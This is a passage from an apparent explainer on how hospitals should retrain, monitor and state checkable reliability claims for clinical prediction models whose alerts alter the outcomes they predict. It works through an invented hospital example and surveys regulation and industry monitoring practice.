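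In this example, leaving the model alone is more accurate than retraining it on all the records. Retraining on altered records makes the score too low by h, the share of events staff avert, times the new underlying risk. Here that is 0.5 × 30%, or 15 percentage points. Leaving the model alone makes the score wrong by the change in underlying risk, which is 10 points here. If staff averted only a fifth of events, retraining would be more accurate, with an error of 6 points.

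An error's effect on patients matters more than its size. A score of 40% is too high, but staff still treat the same patients as they would at 30%. A score of 15% is below the 25% treatment threshold, so staff would treat none of the 1,000 patients, and deteriorations would double from 150 to 300.

A hold-out group gives the cleanest data, but it has the drawbacks described in the previous section. With only 50 patients, the group is too small to train a new model with dozens of features. It could be enough to recalibrate the old model, which keeps the model's ranking of patients and adjusts its scores with one or two numbers. Recalibration would be enough if every patient's risk had fallen by about a quarter, but it couldn't correct a model that had started to rank patients badly.

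To correct for treatment, the developer fits the model on everyone's records with treatment as an input, then uses it to estimate each patient's risk without treatment. This requires the same assumptions as estimating performance did, including that some patients of every kind go untreated. Vaid and colleagues tried a cruder version, adding a feature that marked whether staff had acted on a prediction. The feature mostly restored one measure of accuracy in the retraining scenario but not specificity, and the models tended to rely on it too heavily.

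Another option is to drop the patients whom the model influenced from the retraining data. Adam and colleagues dropped every new case with a positive prediction, and this worked almost as well as removing only the wrong labels, which no real developer could identify. Dropping some positive cases at random worked nearly as well. Dropping the ones where the model was least confident worked less well, even though those should have been the most likely to be errors. The success may be specific to these data, because dropping positive predictions improved AUC even without feedback.

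It also depended on having the original training data, which still included high-risk patients. If the invented hospital dropped its 1,000 alerted patients and retrained on the other 9,000, the training data would lack the patients the new model most needs to recognise. With a treatment log, the hospital could drop only the treated patients and reweight the untreated ones, if the two groups are exchangeable. Vaid recommends in University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* that health systems promptly start tracking the people affected by predictions.

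A model that forecasts demand for beds should learn from all the records, because demand depends on how patients fare with treatment. The hospital should keep this model separate from the alerts, because its low scores for successfully treated patients would suggest that doctors could stop treating them.

### A rule for retraining after an alarm

An alarm alone isn't a reason to retrain. The hospital first goes through the checks in the section on monitoring, and what it does next depends on the result:

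| What the checks show | What to do |
|---|---|
| Faulty data, or a change in how staff record outcomes | Fix the fault and keep the model |
| Staff act on alerts more or less often than before | Keep the model and update the expected observed performance |
| Risk has changed, and there are enough unaffected outcomes | Retrain on those outcomes |
| Risk has changed, but there are only a few unaffected outcomes | Recalibrate, and collect more |
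| Risk has changed, there are no unaffected outcomes, but a treatment log and a credible effect estimate exist | Retrain with a correction for treatment, over the plausible range of effects |
| Risk has changed, and none of these is available | Retrain on all records only if h times the new risk is clearly smaller than the change in risk; otherwise keep the model or restrict its use, and start a hold-out group or a lottery |

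In the last row, the hospital doesn't know h or the new risk, but it can try plausible values. Suppose the recorded rate is 15%, the old score is 40%, and staff avert between 10% and 20% of events. The new risk is then between 17% and 19%. Retraining is better here, because it would be off by at most 4 points, while the old model is off by at least 21. If staff might avert anywhere from 10% to 60% of events, the new risk could be as high as 38%, and the better choice would depend on whether the true share is nearer the low or high end of that range.

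Before replacing the old model, the hospital should test both models on the same unaffected outcomes, held out from retraining. It should compare their AUCs and their false positive rates at the threshold staff will use. It should also count the patients who would gain or lose an alert under the new model. If many would lose one, someone should read a sample of their files to check whether they are really at lower risk or only look that way because treatment has been working.

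The hospital should keep the old model so that it can switch back. It should also keep the data from before the first deployment, because it can never collect them again. It should retrain only after outcomes are final.

An automatic retraining schedule skips all of these checks. An institution that still wants one can let the software fit a new model every quarter but require a person to approve its release. Staff can also compare the unreleased models to diagnose problems with retraining. If the score for the same kind of patient falls with each refit while the rate in the hold-out group stays at 40%, the new models are learning the effect of treatment, and the hospital should keep its current model.

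## Stating and checking a claim of long-term reliability

A hospital that has monitored and retrained its model still has to tell managers, patients or a regulator how far they can rely on it. A vendor might say "the model is 80% sensitive". At the invented hospital this was true in year one and false in year two, when underlying sensitivity fell to 75%. Nobody could check the claim in either year, because it doesn't specify which patients it covers, for how long, or which outcomes count.

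### The parts of a checkable claim

Suppose the hospital ran the model silently in 2026, will launch it in January 2027, and will then withhold a random 5% of alerts from staff. It could make this claim:

| Part | The hospital's claim |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults on its general wards, about 10,000 a year |
| Use | Version 3 of the model, which alerts ward staff at a score of 25% or more |
| Measure | Underlying sensitivity: among patients who would deteriorate within 48 hours without the model, the share who trigger an alert |
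| Minimum | 70% |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Error rate | About a 5% chance of confirming the claim if the true figure is only 70% |
| Assumed response | Staff treat about 80% of the patients whose alerts they see, and care for patients without an alert as they would without the model |
| Outcomes observed | Unaltered for 9,000 patients without an alert and 50 whose alerts the hospital withholds; possibly altered for the other 950 |
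| What ends the claim | A new version, alert threshold or treatment; a new type of ward; a new way of recording deterioration; a treatment rate outside 70% to 90%; an end to withholding |

The hospital sets the minimum sensitivity at 70%, although it believes the true figure is 80%, because so few outcomes are available to test the claim. In 2027 it expects 100 deteriorations among the 9,000 patients without an alert and 20 among the 50 whose alerts it withholds. Each withheld alert represents 20 alerts, so the 20 deteriorations count as 400, and the estimated sensitivity is 400 out of 500, or 80%. With 15 deteriorations instead of 20, the estimate would be 75%, and with 25 it would be 83%. When chance variation in both groups is included, the margin of error runs from about 73% to 86%.

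To keep the error rate near 5%, the hospital confirms the claim only if its estimate is well above the minimum. A higher minimum therefore makes a good model more likely to fail:

| Minimum claimed | Chance of confirming it if true sensitivity is 80% |
|---|---|
| 65% | 99% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 75% | 42% |
| 80% | 5% |

A hospital that promised its model would catch at least 80% of cases would fail to confirm this 19 times in 20, even if the model caught exactly 80%. To have an 80% chance of confirming a minimum of 75%, the hospital would need three years of data. To have the same chance after one year, it would have to withhold more than 400 of the 1,000 alerts, which would lead to at least 80 extra deteriorations.

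Reporting only the overall share of outcomes observed would make the evidence for the model's sensitivity look much better than it is. The hospital will have unaltered outcomes for 9,050 of 10,000 patients, or about 90%. But sensitivity depends only on the patients who would deteriorate without the model, and the hospital will have unaltered outcomes for only 120 of about 500 of them, or 24%.

The assumed response matters because the estimate would fall if staff neglected patients without an alert, even if the model stayed the same (see the section on estimation). The hospital can also use the assumed response to predict the sensitivity it will observe in its ordinary records, which is about two-thirds if staff avert half of the events among patients whose alerts they see.

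"Without the model" needs a definition too. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do if it had no predictive model, which is often to apply manual rules about who gets priority. The hospital, for example, might score vital signs on an older paper chart. If it scrapped the chart when it bought the model, staff in the hold-out group would have neither, and the hospital would be comparing the model with care it had not given before.

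The events in the last row end the claim because evidence from before the change may not apply after it, even though the model may be as good as it was.

### Why a test before launch is not enough

Suppose the model flagged 400 of the 500 patients who deteriorated during the silent run. Its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. That is much narrower than the hospital can achieve in 2027 by withholding 5% of alerts, but it accounts only for chance variation in which patients arrived in 2026. If sensitivity later fell to 75%, as in the example's year two, it would be outside that range.

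The hospital could pool the silent run with the 2027 data to get a more precise estimate. But pooling assumes that the model still performs as it did in 2026, which is what the hospital is trying to check.

Liu and colleagues argue that introducing a prediction amounts to a change of policy, because it alters how people make decisions. A test in which nobody sees the predictions can't show how staff will respond. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that hospitals have put to use. It describes an early warning score at two Duke University hospitals whose alerts nurses ignored 86% of the time. The alerts had no detectable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. With a readmission model at Duke, staff could offer help to only about a quarter of the patients it flagged at discharge, because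 they lacked the resources and a clear plan.

A vendor's performance figure is even weaker evidence. Many public agencies buy models because they lack the data or staff to build their own, and Liu and colleagues warn that these buyers can't rely on performance figures from a different population. Amusa and colleagues cite a systematic review in which only about 10% of clinical prediction models had been tested on outside data.

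### What to demand at each stage

The evidence that an assessor can reasonably demand changes over a model's life:

| Stage | What anyone can know | Evidence to demand | Who holds it | Reason to restrict or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Accuracy on past patients under past care | Treatments and other models in use at the time; how developers labelled untested patients | Vendor or developer | Labels reflect who got tested or treated, and nobody corrected for this |
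| Silent running | Accuracy on local patients before anyone responds | Scores stored at the time, with missing inputs and final outcomes | Hospital analysts | Performance below the planned minimum |
| Limited launch | How staff respond, and early signs of benefit or harm | A treatment log and a randomised comparison | Ward managers and trial team | Staff ignore most alerts, or patients do worse |
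| Full use | Whether the claim still holds, within its margin of error | Hold-out results, treatment rates and a dated list of changes | Several teams | Signs of harm, or an event that ends the claim |
| Update | Whether the new version beats the old one | Both versions' results on the same unaltered outcomes | Developer and hospital | More errors at the threshold staff use, or no way to switch back |
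| Retirement | How patients fare once the model is gone | Outcomes after shutdown; archived scores and logs | Hospital records office | Reuse under the old claim |

Once a model is in full use, evidence of its reliability tends to be scattered across teams. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 people who build or run predictive systems. Data engineers usually checked the source tables, machine learning teams checked the predictions, and business staff often watched the final decisions. One team spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the source data. The team recorded every version of its settings, but nobody matched those versions to the monitoring charts.

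Legal and commercial barriers make this worse when several companies are involved. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, cites concerns that developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information, and that activity logs may contain personal data they can't legally share. A hospital should settle who will have access to what information before it signs a contract. It could require the vendor to give notice of every new version and to hand over each score as staff saw it. It could also appoint one person with access to all the records.

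Some triggers for withdrawing a model can be checked without outcome data. Amusa and colleagues report that alerts from a sepsis model rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic and that the model was temporarily taken out of use because its behaviour had changed.

A hospital should respond differently to lost evidence and to evidence of harm. If the treatment log breaks, the claim loses its support, but the model may still be averting about 200 deteriorations a year. Switching it off for three months during the repair would then lead to about 50 more deteriorations. It makes more sense for the hospital to set a deadline for restoring the log, and perhaps to avoid extending the model to new wards in the meantime. If a randomised comparison shows that patients with alerts do worse, the hospital should withdraw the alerts at once.

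Retiring the model gives the hospital a last chance to measure its effect. If the hospital switches it off one ward at a time, in random order, it can compare the wards that have stopped using the model with those that still use it. Care on the wards that have stopped may not match care before the launch, because nurses who have relied on alerts for years may have lost the habit of checking patients unprompted. The comparison still shows how stopping this model affects patients at this hospital, which the hospital needs to know before it retires another one.

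### Questions for an auditor

An auditor with a day to spend could start with these questions:

| Question | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| What would your records look like if every treatment had worked? | Staff mistake observed performance for underlying performance |
| How do you know these ten patients had no event? | The database counts untested people as healthy |
| At each score, how many people got each decision? | For some kinds of people, nobody got the decision that reveals the outcome |
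| Which version, alert threshold and staffing levels does this figure cover? | One number mixes several models or periods |
| What would staff do tomorrow if the model went offline? | Nobody has defined "without the model" |
| Whose outcomes did you use for the last retraining? | The new version has learned the effect of treatment |
| What result would have made you withdraw the model, and when did you write that down? | The claim could never have failed |

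The auditor should also test the monitoring. One way is to copy last year's data, alter the outcomes so that underlying PPV falls from 40% to 30% halfway through, and run the monitoring software on the copy. At the invented hospital, which withholds about one alert a week, the cumulative-sum chart described earlier would take nearly four years to raise an alarm. Even when working as designed, the chart would be too slow to detect such a fall within the term of a one-year claim.

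### What organisations do in practice

The teams that Leest and colleagues spoke to worked in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Monitoring concentrated on what is easy to see:

| What teams reported | Sessions, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Tracking the model's predictions | 6 |
| Tracking the actions that followed | 4 |
| Tracking outcomes | 4 |
| Finding that the system's own actions hid outcomes | 3 |
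| Withholding action from a small group | 2 |
| Wanting to withhold action but being unable to | 2 |

In three sessions, teams said their system's actions hid outcomes, but a team kept a hold-out group in only one of them. Teams in the other two said that regulation or business risk prevented it. One of those teams asked customers whether an intervention had been appropriate, which is better than nothing but depends on customers knowing what would have happened without it.

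Data problems were the most common kind of failure these teams described in six of the seven sessions, and one team took months to notice that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. This supports checking the data pipeline first after an alarm. In five sessions, teams relied partly on colleagues to complain when an output looked wrong. Colleagues can spot an absurd prediction, but they would also complain about an alert that looked wrong because treatment had worked.

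These were small groups of volunteers describing their own work, so the counts don't measure how common each practice is elsewhere. But they do show that some teams understand the problem of hidden outcomes and still can't collect the evidence to solve it.

Research on monitoring gives such teams little help. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 publications, including academic papers, blogs and software manuals. Only eight, or about 6%, explicitly aimed to monitor a model with few or no recorded outcomes. (The review's figure of 3.3% is a share of all the goals it counted, and many publications had several.) Only one named the effect of predictions on treatment as a limitation of its method.

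Nearly half of the publications proposed monitoring that needs no outcomes. Many of these methods can't fully make up for scarce outcomes, because they compare inputs or scores over time, and a model's sensitivity can halve without either changing (see the section on monitoring).

Only 18 of the 136 publications tested their ideas in industry or with practitioners. More than half relied on laboratory experiments, simulations or similar academic tests. Naveed and colleagues excluded papers that only present a method for detecting drift, so they probably missed some statistical work on hidden outcomes. But a team looking for a ready-made monitoring tool would be choosing from much the same work that the review covered. Amusa and colleagues found that few papers on models deployed in hospitals described any ongoing monitoring.

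### What official rules ask for

American bank regulators recently loosened their approach to model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

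The guidance recommends continued monitoring after launch and "outcomes analysis", which means comparing a model's outputs with real-world outcomes. A refused applicant has no outcome to compare, and the guidance doesn't explain what to do about that. It also doesn't mention defaults that a higher interest rate may have caused. A bank could therefore follow the guidance closely while testing its credit score only on the people it accepted.

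Other parts of the guidance are more useful. It says banks should consider how their models affect one another. That advice might have prompted someone to look for the kind of damage the kidney model did to the death model. It also says a bank should check a vendor's model against outcomes even if the vendor won't reveal the code.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), one of the agencies that issued the guidance, described it as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden. The same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, so the approach may change again. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 model-risk principles for banks also call for performance monitoring.

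The NIST report by Rao and colleagues collects problems from three workshops and 87 papers, mostly with generative AI in mind, and sets no requirements. Workshop participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against and no clear plan for responding to an anomaly. The report lists drift and feedback loops between people and AI among the unsolved challenges, so an institution can cite it as evidence of these problems but not as a method for dealing with them.

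The European Union's AI Act addresses the problem more directly. Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale, and requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. This clearly applies to a model that retrains on records it has shaped. It is less clear whether it would help with a fixed model whose successful alerts look like false alarms. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life. A provider that collected only observed performance could still draw the wrong conclusion, however much data it had. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

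In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device file a predetermined change control plan, which describes how the maker may modify the device's software and how it will test each change. For a model that predicts deterioration, the choice of test outcomes matters most. If the plan allows testing against any recorded outcome, a new version could pass because it had learned which patients treatment usually saves. In 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life and a request for public comment on how to measure their real-world performance, neither of which creates a binding duty.

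### How strict the duties should be

The case for stricter duties starts with incentives, because institutions pay for monitoring while patients and applicants bear most of the harm from a bad model and usually can't detect it. In the focus groups, early-stage teams put building models ahead of running experiments, partly because experiments were expensive and the effects were small. Rao and colleagues also list competitive pressure and administrative burden as barriers to monitoring. An institution that looks carefully for faults may also seem worse than a rival that doesn't, and voluntary guidance doesn't change that.

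The argument against delaying a model's launch is that patients can die in the meantime. Amusa and colleagues describe COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego. After its launch, the death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, equivalent to 22 more survivors in five months. If the model caused the whole drop, a rule that delayed it by six months would have led to about 26 more deaths. The study compared periods before and after the launch, so other changes in care may explain part of the drop.

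The same argument about delay would have applied to the early warning score whose alerts nurses mostly ignored. Nobody can be sure before launch which kind of model they have, which favours a limited launch over a long ban or immediate full use. The Federal Reserve's guidance similarly allows a bank, in urgent cases, to use a model before completing validation if it takes precautions such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

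Cost is a weak objection to requiring an institution to write down a claim, keep a treatment log and name the events that end the claim. These duties cost little compared with buying and running the model, and an institution that can't afford them probably can't run the model safely. Proving underlying performance at every site is much harder. A hospital a fifth the size of the invented one, withholding the same 5% of alerts, would need five years to collect as much evidence as the larger hospital collects in one. Requiring such proof from every hospital would keep useful models out of small ones, or lead them to file reports with too little evidence to prove anything.

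Small hospitals that use the same model could instead pool their withheld alerts, with the vendor paying for the analysis. Each would keep its own treatment log, because hospitals respond to alerts so differently. Pooled results could still hide the model's failure at one hospital, so each would also need to check its own inputs and total number of deteriorations.

Stricter duties would also have to fit with other rules. Teams in two of the focus groups couldn't withhold action from anyone, partly because of regulation. If a regulator forbids hold-out groups and also demands proof of underlying performance, such teams may have no way to collect that proof. The regulator would have to allow a small hold-out group or accept a range for that performance, based on a treatment log and a separate estimate of how well the treatment works.
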